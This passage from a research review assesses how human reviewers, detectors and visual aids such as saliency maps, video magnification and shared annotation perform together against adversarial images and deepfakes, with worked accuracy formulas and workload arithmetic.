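That comparison overstates the benefit of adding a person, because anyone who had the strongest classifier would use it. The strongest classifier alone scored 89.95%, almost the same as the weaker classifier and the person together (90.05%). But adding a person to the strongest classifier raised its score more (2.71 points) than adding another classifier did (1.19 points), so the person still contributed something the models lacked.

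The gains would probably be smaller with better models. Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers on crowd workers' labels, including the errors, and classifiers trained on correct labels do far better on CIFAR-10. Their rule also depends on the model's confidence, which an attacker can raise. However, attacks often transfer between models, so a second model may add even less under attack than it did in their study.

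### Deepfake viewers who saw a detector's prediction

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) reports two online experiments with 15,016 participants in total. Most of the videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a detection software competition with $1 million in prizes. These were ten-second clips of unknown actors making uncontroversial remarks, so viewers had to judge mostly from the picture. The machine detector was the competition's winning entry, which looks for faces in a sample of still frames and had correctly classified 65% of the competition's 4,000 test videos.

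In the first experiment, 5,524 people saw a deepfake next to the video it was made from and picked the fake. Of the 882 who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored above the detector's 65%. This does not show that most people are better than the detector, because the detector was tested on different videos and on one video at a time, which is harder. By the formulas given earlier, a judge who gets 65% of single videos right should get about 71% of pairs right.

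In their second experiment, Groh and colleagues gave people and the detector the same 50 videos, half of them fake, one at a time. They recruited 304 participants, and another 9,188 found the website on their own.

| Judge | Accuracy on the 50 videos |
|---|---|
| Recruited participants, individually | 66% |
| Recruited participants, individually, after seeing the detector's prediction | 73% |
| Recruited participants, answers averaged for each video | 76% |
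| Other visitors, individually | 69% |
| Other visitors, answers averaged for each video | 80% |
| Detector | 80% |

The detector happened to do much better on this sample than on the full set of 4,000 videos. It outperformed individual recruited participants because it caught more of the fakes (84%, compared with their 57%). On genuine videos, the detector and the participants were almost equally accurate (76% and 75%).

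People and the detector mostly failed on different videos. The detector was wrong or undecided on ten, and the crowd's average answer failed on only two of these, about as many as would be expected if the errors were unrelated. Both videos were fakes. One was extremely blurry, and the other showed an actress from below, with a lot of light reflecting off her glasses.

People and the detector also seem to use different cues. The detector did slightly better on grainy, blurry or dark videos, but it often misjudged genuine videos with two people in them, which viewers judged without difficulty. A black bar over the actors' eyes lowered the recruited participants' accuracy by 4.4 points and had almost no effect on the detector. *Deepfake detection* (2020) describes a similar contrast in a test on 120 videos, where two other detectors did poorly on fakes that people found very easy to spot.

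### When the detector was wrong

After each answer in the second experiment, the website showed the detector's estimated probability that the video was fake and let the participant revise the answer. Participants changed their confidence in 24% of trials and switched between "real" and "fake" in about half of those. Their accuracy rose by an average of 10.4 points on the 40 videos that the detector got right and fell by an average of 2.7 points on the 10 where it was wrong or undecided. The largest drop was 18 points, on the blurry fake, which the detector had rated 28% likely to be fake.

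The small loss of 2.7 points probably understates the effect of an attack, because the detector's output was inconclusive on some of the ten videos. Two other videos, which Groh and colleagues left out of the main analysis, are closer to an attack. They were fakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, and the detector gave them a 2% and 8% probability of being fake, respectively. After participants saw these numbers, their accuracy fell from 56% to 34% on the Kim video and from 70% to 55% on the Putin video. At least 39% of the people who had been right about the Kim video, and at least 21% of those who had been right about the Putin video, must have changed to the wrong answer.

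Nobody had attacked the detector. Groh and colleagues suggest that it failed because these fakes altered lip movements, while its training videos contained swapped faces. But an attacker would try to cause this kind of confident error, and two videos are too few to estimate how many reviewers would defer to the detector when it is wrong.

According to the abstract, participants who had access to the detector's predictions were more accurate than either people or the detector alone. This is true only of their averaged answers, which beat both the detector and the unaided crowd at any given false-alarm rate. Individuals who saw the predictions reached 73% accuracy, better than people without the detector but worse than the detector by itself. A team with one reviewer per image should therefore expect the individual result.

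### Advice that people leave unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, reanalysed the data to see how much useful information the participants' decisions contained. They imagined a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows how often each signal goes with a fake, and defined:

information value = best expected score with the signal − best expected score without it

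The score depends on the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine video. If half of all videos are fake and there is no other information, the best answer is always 50%, and the average squared error is 0.25. If a detector singles out a group of videos of which 90% are fake, the best answer for that group is 90%, which reduces its average squared error by 0.16, to 0.09.

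Guo and colleagues compared the detector's predictions and the human decisions with the total value of the information in the data, which included both of these and seven hand-labelled features such as blur and flickering faces. The detector's predictions carried about 65% of the total and the unaided human decisions about 15%. Decisions that people made after seeing the predictions carried only about 30%, so participants lost more than half of the information they had been shown.

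They could have kept it by copying the detector, which would have worked well on these 50 videos. Under attack, copying the detector would be the worst thing to do, because information value depends on signals keeping their usual meaning, and an attacker changes what a prediction of "2% likely to be fake" means.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar loss across many fields. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result was a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread between participants. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

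The human-AI team beat both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments, in which both tasks used the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
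| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer over the AI's. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the pooled result mostly reflects how AI performs as an advisor.

When an attack targets a recognisable object, the person is the stronger partner, as in the favourable group that includes the bird pictures. But the AI in the bird task was mediocre throughout, so its users could learn to be wary of it. A reviewer of attacked images works with a model that is usually right but fails on the attacker's images. After good advice on all the other images, the reviewer may have learned to stop checking, a habit known as automation bias.

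Vaccaro and colleagues also note that average accuracy is the wrong measure where rare errors have very serious consequences. A reviewer who slightly lowers a team's average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent some of those errors, which may well include successful attacks.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

People who see a model's answer have to judge both the image and the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called the hybrid confirmation tree, which removes the second task. A person and a model judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. When there are only two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote between two people and one model, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the model disagree.

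Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI-as-advisor on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, judging news headlines, predicting rearrests and spotting the deepfakes from the experiment by Groh and colleagues. None of the datasets was adversarial. The researchers simulated the tree rather than running it live, using judgements people had made without advice to calculate what every possible pair of people would have decided with the model.

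The tree did better on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. Its advantage depended on the model being right, which it was in 77% of cases. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than AI-as-advisor when the model was right, but 11.89 points less accurate when the model was wrong. In the cases where the model was wrong, the tree was also 17.19 points less accurate than a person without any AI.

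The two arrangements settle disagreements differently, as these shares of correct final answers show:

| When the first person and the model disagree | AI-as-advisor | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 34% | 71% |
| The model is wrong | 80% | 47% |

With AI-as-advisor, people mostly kept their first answer. When the model's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. If switching to a correct answer counts as a hit and switching to a wrong one as a false alarm, these pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 and a bias (c) of about 0.6. People could barely tell good advice from bad, and they tended to reject both.

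The second person in the tree did not know the model's answer but still chose it 53% of the time when it was wrong. People and models evidently found some of the same cases hard, such as an unusual mole or a convincing fake. Adversarial errors may overlap less with human errors, since an attacker can make a model fail on an image that people would find easy.

The tree takes more labour because 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second reviewer. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to the best reviewers, who then see only the disputed cases. With a first reviewer of middling skill, the tree scored 9.7 points higher than AI-as-advisor when the second reviewer was highly accurate, and 3.3 points lower when the second reviewer was poor.

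### Both arrangements under attack

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of each arrangement. Let p be each person's accuracy and a the AI model's accuracy. Let r be the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt, and w the share of wrong opposing advice they adopt.

tree = p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

advisor = p·a + p·(1 − a)·(1 − w) + (1 − p)·a·r

The first term in each formula covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The second term covers cases where the first person is right and the model is wrong, and the third covers the reverse. In both of these terms, the tree gives the right answer only if the second person is right. The advisor arrangement gives the right answer only if the first person rejects the model's advice in the second term and accepts it in the third.

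The formulas give a rough idea of what an attack would do. This worked example is not a result from the ten datasets, although it borrows their advice-taking rates, with r at 0.34 and w at 0.20. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, and the model is right on 90% of ordinary images but only 10% of attacked ones:

tree, ordinary images = 0.630 + 0.049 + 0.189 = 0.868

advisor, ordinary images = 0.630 + 0.056 + 0.092 = 0.778

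tree, attacked images = 0.070 + 0.441 + 0.021 = 0.532

advisor, attacked images = 0.070 + 0.504 + 0.010 = 0.584

Both arrangements beat the person alone, who scores 0.700, on ordinary images, and the tree does much better than the other arrangement. On attacked images, both do worse than the person alone, and the tree does worst.

If one image in a hundred is attacked, the tree still has a higher overall accuracy (0.865) than the advisor arrangement (0.776), which would hide the tree's weakness.

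The example assumes that the errors of the two people and the model are unrelated, that there are only two possible answers, and that an attack changes neither the people's accuracy nor how they treat advice. The last assumption matters most for the comparison. If reviewers gave way to a confident wrong answer as often as viewers of the Kim video did, w would be at least 0.39 and the advisor arrangement would score about 0.46 on attacked images, lower than the tree's score.

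On images that the model gets wrong, the tree is right only if both people are right, which has a probability of p². The advisor arrangement is right if the first person is right and resists the advice, which has a probability of p·(1 − w). The tree is therefore better on these images when p is greater than 1 − w, that is, when a fresh reviewer is more likely to be right than the first reviewer is to resist the advice. With w at 0.20, reviewers must be more than 80% accurate for the tree to be better.

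People easily exceed that on many objects. If they are right 98% of the time, the same formulas give:

| Images | Person alone | Tree | Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (model 90% accurate) | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
| Attacked (model 10% accurate) | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.804 |

The figure of 0.804 is probably too low, since someone looking at a clear picture of a tank would surely accept "ambulance" less than one time in five. But reviewers would have to accept wrong advice less than about 2% of the time to match the tree. So separate judgements look safer than advice for recognisable objects, though a person alone does slightly better on the attacked images.

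### Disagreement as an alarm

When a person and a model give different answers, one explanation is that someone has attacked the image. How strongly a disagreement points to an attack depends on how often the two disagree anyway. With two possible answers and unrelated errors, the rate is:

chance of disagreement = p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·a

The table uses the same model accuracies as before, 90% on ordinary images and 10% on attacked ones.

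| Person's accuracy | Disagreement on ordinary images | Disagreement on attacked images | How many times likelier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 34.0% | 66.0% | 1.9 |
| 98% | 11.6% | 88.4% | 7.6 |

If a person is right 70% of the time, many of the disagreements on ordinary images come from the person's mistakes, which makes the alarm less useful. The alarm works better when there are many possible labels, because a person who misreads an image will seldom choose the same wrong label as the model. If the two never chose the same wrong label, the figure of 1.9 would rise to 2.5.

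When attacks are rare, a single disagreement between the person and the model is weak evidence of an attack. If one image in a hundred is attacked, about 7% of disagreements involve an attack when the person is 98% accurate, and about 2% when the person is 70% accurate. Several disagreements over images from one source are stronger evidence. Suppose one account in a hundred sends only attacked images and the rest send none. If the person and the model disagree on three images in a row from the same account, the chance that it belongs to an attacker is about 82% with the more accurate person and 7% with the less accurate one.

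The alarm works only if the person answers before seeing the model's label. A reviewer who sees "ambulance" first and goes along with it leaves no disagreement to record. An AI-as-advisor system can keep the alarm by collecting the person's first answer before showing the advice, as the deepfake website did.

When the model and the first person disagree, the tree's usual procedure looks questionable because it still gives the suspect model one of the three votes. A team could instead drop the model's answer and take the majority answer of three people. With people who are 70% accurate, this raises accuracy on attacked images from 0.532 to 0.658 but lowers it on ordinary images from 0.868 to 0.826. With people who are 98% accurate, accuracy on attacked images rises from 0.964 to 0.982, slightly above that of one person alone. Each disputed image then needs two extra reviewers instead of one.

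With highly accurate reviewers, about 12% of ordinary images and 88% of attacked ones go to further review, so this arrangement is also vulnerable to flooding. To avoid the alarm, an attacker can choose images that people find ambiguous, such as a spider half hidden in leaves, because an unsure reviewer will more often agree with the model by mistake.

### Recognisable objects and convincing fakes

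The alarm suits attacks on objects that people recognise at a glance, such as the tank labelled as an ambulance. If a person sees the image and can name the object, a rule for comparing their answer with the machine's is enough to catch most such errors.

Attacks are harder to detect on manipulated media, because the detector labels both an attacked fake and a genuine picture "real". A reviewer's disagreement with the detector is therefore useful as an alarm only to the extent that the reviewer calls fakes "fake" more often than genuine pictures. In the face study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, students called real faces fake about as often as fake ones, so their disagreement with a deceived detector would not help identify an attack. On videos, a disagreement would be twice as likely on an attacked fake as on a genuine clip.

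The arrangement also affects how many fakes are caught once an attack has made the detector label them real. The tree rejects such a fake only if two people independently call it fake. If reviewers performed like these students and their errors were unrelated, that would happen for about 10% of the fake faces and 25% of the fake videos. Under AI-as-advisor, the team would reject about 25% of the faces and 40% of the videos if people accepted one in five pieces of wrong advice. A student who ignored the detector would catch 31% of the faces and 50% of the videos, but would also raise many false alarms.

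People can check the content of some fakes against what they know. Groh and colleagues suggest that viewers may have asked whether Kim or Putin speaks English, or would say such a thing. On the videos of Kim and Putin, 60% of the recruited participants did better than the detector, compared with 13% on the videos of unknown actors. A reviewer who knows the person or event in a video can have a good reason to disagree with the detector, even if the fake has no visible flaw.

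## Visual explanations for reviewers and human attention maps for training

A reviewer who sees only a model's label can't tell how the model arrived at it. A saliency map marks the image regions that most influenced the model's output, so the reviewer can check whether they are relevant to the label. If a model labels a photograph of a tank "ambulance" and the map marks a piece of sky, something is wrong with the model or the image.

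At a 2022 workshop of ICML, a large machine learning conference, McCoppin and colleagues proposed a review tool built around saliency maps. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work. In their prototype, the "poisoned" or "benign" sorting tool mentioned earlier, analysts use these maps and work from cards that show an image and its metadata. The detection model learns from their choices through active learning, which aims to get more from each human label, usually by choosing the images whose labels would improve the model most.

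The appeal is that a few analysts could train a detector to check far more images than they could themselves. But the detector would also learn their mistakes, and attackers may try to influence which images it asks about. McCoppin and colleagues set out four questions for the tool to explore:

1. How do detection models compare with human analysts at spotting attacks?
2. Which explanations do users find useful and convincing?
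3. Do explanations that are harder to manipulate improve people's performance?
4. Which attacks are really invisible, and what tools could make them easier to see?

They report no results from users, and there seems to be no follow-up study of the tool. Partial answers to the second and third questions come from research on saliency maps in general, most of which did not involve attacks.

### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

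The prototype makes its maps with Grad-CAM, the most common method in the research reviewed in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024). Grad-CAM works on networks that scan an image for learned patterns, such as wheels or fur, and record where each pattern occurs.

1. The network processes the image. Its last scanning layer produces a stack of small grids, one per pattern, whose values show how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the image. A ResNet-50 network given an image of 224 by 224 pixels produces 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells.
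2. The user picks a label to explain, usually the network's answer. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for that label would change with a small change to each value in each grid.
3. It averages these slopes over each grid to get one weight per pattern. A positive weight means that more of the pattern raises the label's score.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative totals with zero.
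5. It enlarges the result to the size of the image and lays it over the picture as a heat map.

With Aₖ for the grid of pattern k and s for the label's score, the calculation is:

wₖ = average over all cells of ∂s/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ)

Suppose only two patterns matter, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where their strengths are 4 and 1, the total is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the map is bright. In a cell where their strengths are 0 and 5, the total is −1.0, which is set to zero, so the map is dark.

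A visible patch should produce the clearest mismatch. If a sticker makes a network label a banana "toaster", the map for "toaster" should be brightest over the sticker. A faint perturbation covers the whole picture, so in a photo of a tank, the map could highlight the background or the tank. If it highlights the tank, the reviewer sees the right region marked but the wrong label. As Müller notes, saliency maps show where a model is attending but not what it does with the information.

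Mismatches also occur without an attack, because networks use an object's surroundings as clues. Redgrave and Czajka give the example of a feeder that helps a network recognise a hummingbird. A reviewer who treated every mismatch as a sign of tampering would raise many false alarms.

### Whether maps help people catch errors

Müller's review covers 68 user studies, of which 47 compared people who saw saliency maps with people who did not. Maps improved performance in 26 of these, worsened it in 14 and made no difference in 33. The counts add up to more than 47 because the effect varied between conditions in some studies. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of performance, so some of these effects may be due to chance.

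The effect of the maps depended on what people had to judge. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer, maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image, such as naming a bird, they usually helped only when the AI was right. Maps are therefore less likely to help a reviewer who has to name the object in an attacked image. It might be better to ask the reviewer whether the model's answer can be trusted.

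*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps and example images help people predict a network's classifications. The study used "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but a network confidently gets wrong. The 160 participants saw a photograph and two labels, and had to predict which label the network had chosen. When the network was wrong, the other label was correct. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw example images for each label, some saw both and some saw neither.

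The table shows the accuracy of a typical participant, calculated from the coefficients of the statistical model that Folke and colleagues fitted.

| Network's answer | No explanation | Saliency maps | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, ordinary photograph | 97% | 95% | 88% |
| Wrong, ordinary photograph | 27% | 44% | 32% |
| Wrong, natural adversarial photograph | 26% | 49% | 35% |

Without maps, people mostly assumed that the network would classify images as they did. With maps, they predicted nearly twice the share of its errors on the natural adversarial photographs, but still missed about half. If a predicted error is counted as an alarm, the maps made people somewhat better at telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.6) and considerably more willing to expect a mistake (c fell from about 1.3 to 0.8).

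A working reviewer would normally see the network's answer, not have to predict it. If the network labels a picture of a tank "ambulance", the reviewer can tell that the label is wrong without a map. Maps could help more when the label is hard to check, as with an unfamiliar type of aircraft, but then the reviewer may not know which parts of the image the model should rely on either.

Explanations can also make a wrong label more believable. In the crowd-worker study from *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, some workers saw whole attacked photographs, while others saw them with an explanation of the network's label. On some images, workers mostly rejected the label without the explanation but accepted it with one. For example, directing attention to the mug on a cluttered desk makes "mug" look like a sensible answer. The paper treats this effect as a benefit, since a label that people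 accept no longer counts as an error, but it is harmful when a reviewer is supposed to catch attacks.

People can also probe a model directly. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports a study in which 15 people marked 50 classifiers as poisoned or clean. One group used saliency maps, which show what the model attended to, and two groups used an interactive tool to attack each classifier and see whether it could be triggered. With five people in each group, the study is too small to settle which approach works better, but it shows that reviewers can test a model themselves as well as look at saliency maps.

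### Maps that an attacker has changed

Attackers can falsify the map as well, by altering an image so that the map changes while the model's label stays the same.

One response is to use explanations that are harder to manipulate. McCoppin and colleagues mention research on these and ask whether something like adversarial training could protect explanation maps. This would keep the maps faithful to the model, but it might not make them more useful. Müller found that the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect on people's performance, so a map that resists manipulation may only preserve the mixed benefits of an ordinary one.

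McCoppin and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's map with a map of human attention. Eye trackers can record where people look, and crowd workers can highlight the parts of a picture they need to recognise it. A program trained on these records can predict where a person would look in a new image. If the two maps disagree, the image may have been manipulated, but the model could also be faulty or the object might not stand out.

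McCoppin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can fool gaze-prediction programs too. Tracking the reviewer's own eyes would avoid that problem. However, comparing a map with either predicted or tracked gaze would not catch a false map that covers the right object, because an "ambulance" map that an attacker has made cover the tank agrees with human gaze.

### Magnifying the flaws in a fake video

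Researchers have tested visual aids more thoroughly on manipulated video. *Deepfake Caricatures* (Fosco, Josephs and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that exaggerates a fake's flaws until people can see them.

People first painted over the parts of known deepfakes that looked unnatural. About 11 people marked each clip, producing some 20,000 annotations on 1,800 videos. A network trained on these annotations then predicted where people would see flaws in a new video. Its predictions correlated with the human maps at 0.745, compared with 0.423 for a simple blob in the middle of the frame.

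A second part of the system enlarges movement in the marked regions. It converts each frame into a compressed code e and calculates, in simplified form:

new code = eᵢ + α · A · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

The difference in brackets is the change from one frame to the next, A is the map of likely flaws, and α sets the strength. Where α · A equals 1, the result is the next frame. Where it equals 5, the change is five times as large, so a slight wobble around a pasted mouth becomes an obvious ripple. The system then turns the codes back into video.

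Fosco and colleagues compared three groups of 30 people on 50 difficult deepfakes and 50 genuine videos. People caught 53% of the fakes without help, 78% when a text label flagged them and 94% when the system distorted them. In a further test, the distortion raised detection by 14 percentage points when people saw a clip for 0.3 seconds and by 43 points when they saw it for five.

*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) tested the method in two larger experiments. In the first, 913 people judged genuine videos mixed with either ordinary or distorted deepfakes. In the basic version of the test, unaided viewers caught 73% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28% of the genuine videos, with a reported d′ of 1.29. The distortion raised detection in all five versions, including ones with blurry video and short clips.

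The second experiment, with 298 participants, followed the design that Groh and colleagues used for detector predictions, but showed the model's prediction as either text or a distorted video. Participants who saw the distorted video accepted the model's suggestion more often and ended up more accurate and more confident, especially on fakes that were moderately or very hard to detect.

Marking suspicious regions seems to achieve less than exaggerating them. Josephs and colleagues describe earlier research in which people working with a 90% accurate model reached only 63% accuracy. They also note that saliency maps did not make people engage with a detector's advice more than text did.

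In the second experiment, though, the model's verdict was always correct because the researchers based it on the true answers, distorting every fake and no genuine videos. The experiment therefore measured how well distortions persuade people when the verdict is right. They could also mislead people when it is wrong. If an attacker adds a perturbation that makes the detector classify a fake as genuine, the system leaves the video undistorted, and viewers who have learned to look for ripples will take their absence as a sign that the video is real. If the system distorts a genuine video by mistake, viewers may be sure that it is fake. A trial with some wrong verdicts would show how large this risk is.

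### Marking suspicious videos together

People can also point out flaws to one another without relying on a detector. *Collab* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser plugin for this. A user who notices something odd draws a rectangle on the video, sets the start and end times, chooses a label such as "blurry" or "unnatural skin", states their confidence from 0 to 100%, and can add a reason.

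Collab merges similar annotations. Each one is a box with a width, a height and a duration, and the program measures how far two boxes coincide:

overlap = volume shared by both boxes / total volume covered by either box

The program merges two boxes if their overlap is at least 40%. Suppose two people draw the same rectangle, one for seconds 2 to 6 and the other for seconds 3 to 7. The boxes share three of the five seconds they cover together, or 60%, so the program merges them. If the second person had marked seconds 4 to 8, the boxes would share two seconds out of six, or 33%, and would stay separate. Later viewers see coloured regions on the video, but the labels and confidence are hidden until they point at a region, so that they have a chance to form their own opinion.

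Zhang and colleagues tested the plugin for seven days with 90 participants on a copy of a social media site. The site held 240 videos, half of them fake, and participants marked anything they found suspicious. A third of the participants used the full system, a third saw everyone's annotations unmerged, and a third saw no annotations from others. A video counted as flagged if the confidence was at least 80%.

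| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Annotations shown but not merged | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
| No annotations from others | 0.786 | 0.818 | 0.795 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The full system did significantly better than the version without other people's annotations. The paper's introduction also claims a significant advantage over unmerged annotations, but the statistical tests in its results do not support this. So most of the benefit may come from seeing where others have found a flaw, and merging may add little.

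Participants who used the full system also drew smaller boxes, with a median of 1.94% of the frame compared with 5.87% for people who worked alone, and they used the vague label "mismatch" less often. They were the least confident group, averaging 86.9% against 93.4% for those who saw no other annotations. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of more careful thought, although some participants worried about copying others.

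The scores are probably a poor measure of how much of the site one person could check. People working alone annotated about 62 videos each, roughly half the number of fakes on the site, so one person could not have caught 82% of the fakes. The figures must either combine several people's answers or cover only the videos each person watched.

Collab's main attraction as a defence is that it does not use a detector, so a perturbation can affect where people draw their boxes only if it is strong enough for them to see. An attacker would have to target the annotators instead. Zhang and colleagues accept that a public version would need protection against coordinated false annotations, and the published merging method looks easy to exploit. It multiplies each person's stated confidence by their average past confidence, then averages the results for each label. Someone who always claims 100% gets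 a score of 1.00, while a careful user who usually says 80% gets 0.64, so one dishonest user could outweigh five careful ones in deciding which label a region shows. Past accuracy would be a safer weight, because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the deepfake studies described earlier.

Magnification and shared annotation both depend on the fake having visible flaws. Dawel of the Australian National University objects to training people to look for flaws because better generators and careful forgers leave fewer of them, and the same objection applies to these aids. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It catalogues the flaws that people can recognise in faces from different generators and uses the catalogue to train people. Training improved their accuracy, and lessons about one generator's flaws worked better than general ones. Faces from newer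 generators were not necessarily harder to detect. These aids may remain useful for longer than Dawel expects, provided someone updates the catalogue and the forger does not discard the flawed pictures.

### Protecting human-marked regions during training

People can also contribute before the model is deployed, by marking what matters in the training images. Redgrave and Czajka, whose survey measured how often people notice perturbations, based their training method, salient information preserving adversarial training, on this idea.

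Ordinary adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, possibly because it teaches the network to ignore fine details that an attack could change, even useful ones. For example, the exact pattern on a wing might be easy for an attack to change but still distinguish two species of sparrow. Redgrave and Czajka try to preserve such details by keeping the training attack away from them.

They start with a map M that has the value 1 where the image matters and 0 elsewhere. At each training step, they compute the usual perturbation δ and then remove it from the marked regions:

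δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

If the attack would raise the red value of two pixels by 8, one on the bird and one on a branch, the change to the bird pixel becomes 8 × (1 − 1) = 0, while the change to the branch pixel remains 8 × (1 − 0) = 8. The network trains on the original image plus δ′. At test time, the attacker can change every pixel, including those on the bird.

For the bird photographs, the human maps were bird outlines supplied with the image collection. These outlines show where the bird is but do not record which parts people looked at. Redgrave and Czajka also made automatic maps from the gradients of another network, marking the smallest set of values that accounted for half of the total gradient.

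They compared these versions with several existing methods. Friendly adversarial training, which uses no maps, replaces the strongest perturbations with the mildest ones that still cause a mistake. Pixel-reweighted adversarial training uses the model's own saliency maps in the opposite way, reducing the perturbation outside the important regions. The results below are for ResNet-50.

| Training method | Clean images | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
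|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.63% | 27.79% | 13.37% | 4.59% |
| Pixel-reweighted training | 46.68% | 38.00% | 17.54% | 4.19% |
| Salient regions protected, human maps | 52.28% | 42.65% | 19.55% | 5.04% |
| Salient regions protected, automatic maps | 57.21% | 43.97% | 13.67% | 1.64% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 53.19% | 43.95% | 20.89% | 5.60% |

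Compared with standard adversarial training, the human maps raised accuracy on clean images by almost 18 percentage points and slightly improved it at 8/255. But friendly adversarial training did a little better than the human maps at every perturbation budget, and it doesn't require people to outline the birds in the images. Its lead on clean images was under one point for this network and 2.4 points for the other network tested, a DenseNet-121 (60.66% against 58.29%).

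The experiment therefore gives no reason to collect human maps when friendly adversarial training is available. Much of the maps' benefit may come from weakening the training attack, which all these alternatives do in some way. Pixel-reweighted training also raised clean accuracy well above the standard method, even though it protects the background rather than the bird. To isolate the value of the human information, researchers could compare the bird outlines with random masks of the same size. They could also add human maps to friendly adversarial training and see whether accuracy improves.

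The human maps gave higher accuracy than the automatic ones under stronger attacks (5.04% compared with 1.64% at 8/255), but lower accuracy on clean images. Redgrave and Czajka point out that the automatic maps include useful objects outside the bird, whereas the human outlines contain only the bird.

### Training a detector on where people see flaws

Fosco and colleagues provide better evidence that human attention can help a model. Besides using their flaw maps to distort videos, they built them into a deepfake detector. Many networks have an attention mechanism, which calculates how strongly each part of an image should influence the processing of the others. The detector multiplies part of this calculation by the predicted flaw map, giving more influence to regions where people would see something odd.

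They then removed or replaced the human information to see what it contributed. The scores are AUC values out of 100, averaged over four video collections.

| Version of the detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| With maps learned from people | 86.04 |
| Ordinary attention, no maps | 83.72 |
| Maps from an automatic method | 80.98 |
| No attention mechanism | 80.78 |
| Fixed map favouring the centre of the frame | 77.91 |

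These comparisons include a control that the bird experiment lacks. Replacing the human maps with automatic ones or a fixed central blob made the detector perform worse than it did with no maps, so the location of the human marks evidently mattered. The gain over ordinary attention averaged 2.3 points, but was only about half a point on one of the four collections. Zhang and colleagues also mention earlier research in which crowd workers' marks on faces helped train more robust detectors of generated images.

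Neither result shows that human attention protects a model from adversarial examples. Fosco and colleagues tested a larger version of their detector on videos with added noise, blur, pixelation or changed contrast, and it mostly did better than older detectors. But these distortions are a much weaker test than a deliberate attack. An attacker with access to the detector could also use gradients through the part that predicts the flaw maps to shift the detector's attention away from the flaws that people had marked.

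## How rarity, workload and misplaced trust limit reviewers

Suppose a system processes a million images a day and 100 of them carry an attack. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other images. The numbers are illustrative, but any team that reviews flagged images faces the same arithmetic:

real attacks flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

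Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 images reviewers receive are real attacks, and another ten attacks never reach them. At ten seconds per image, the review takes 28 hours, more than three people could do in eight-hour shifts, even without breaks.

The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. A detector that caught every attack would add only ten images to the queue, whereas small changes in the false-alarm rate add or remove thousands:

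| Clean images wrongly flagged | Images to review | Share that are real attacks | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,080 | 0.09% | 278 |
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8.3% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 0.5 |

Carlini and Wagner measured a 28% false-alarm rate for the detector from Metzen's team. At that rate, reviewers would have about 778 hours of work a day.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they catch 80% of the attacks in the 28-hour queue and wrongly reject 1% of the clean images, they report 72 real attacks and about 100 false ones, so most of the team's final alarms are wrong.

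Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2022) warn in *DDoD* that attackers can target the limited time and attention of a team's human members as well as its model.

### Why people miss rare targets

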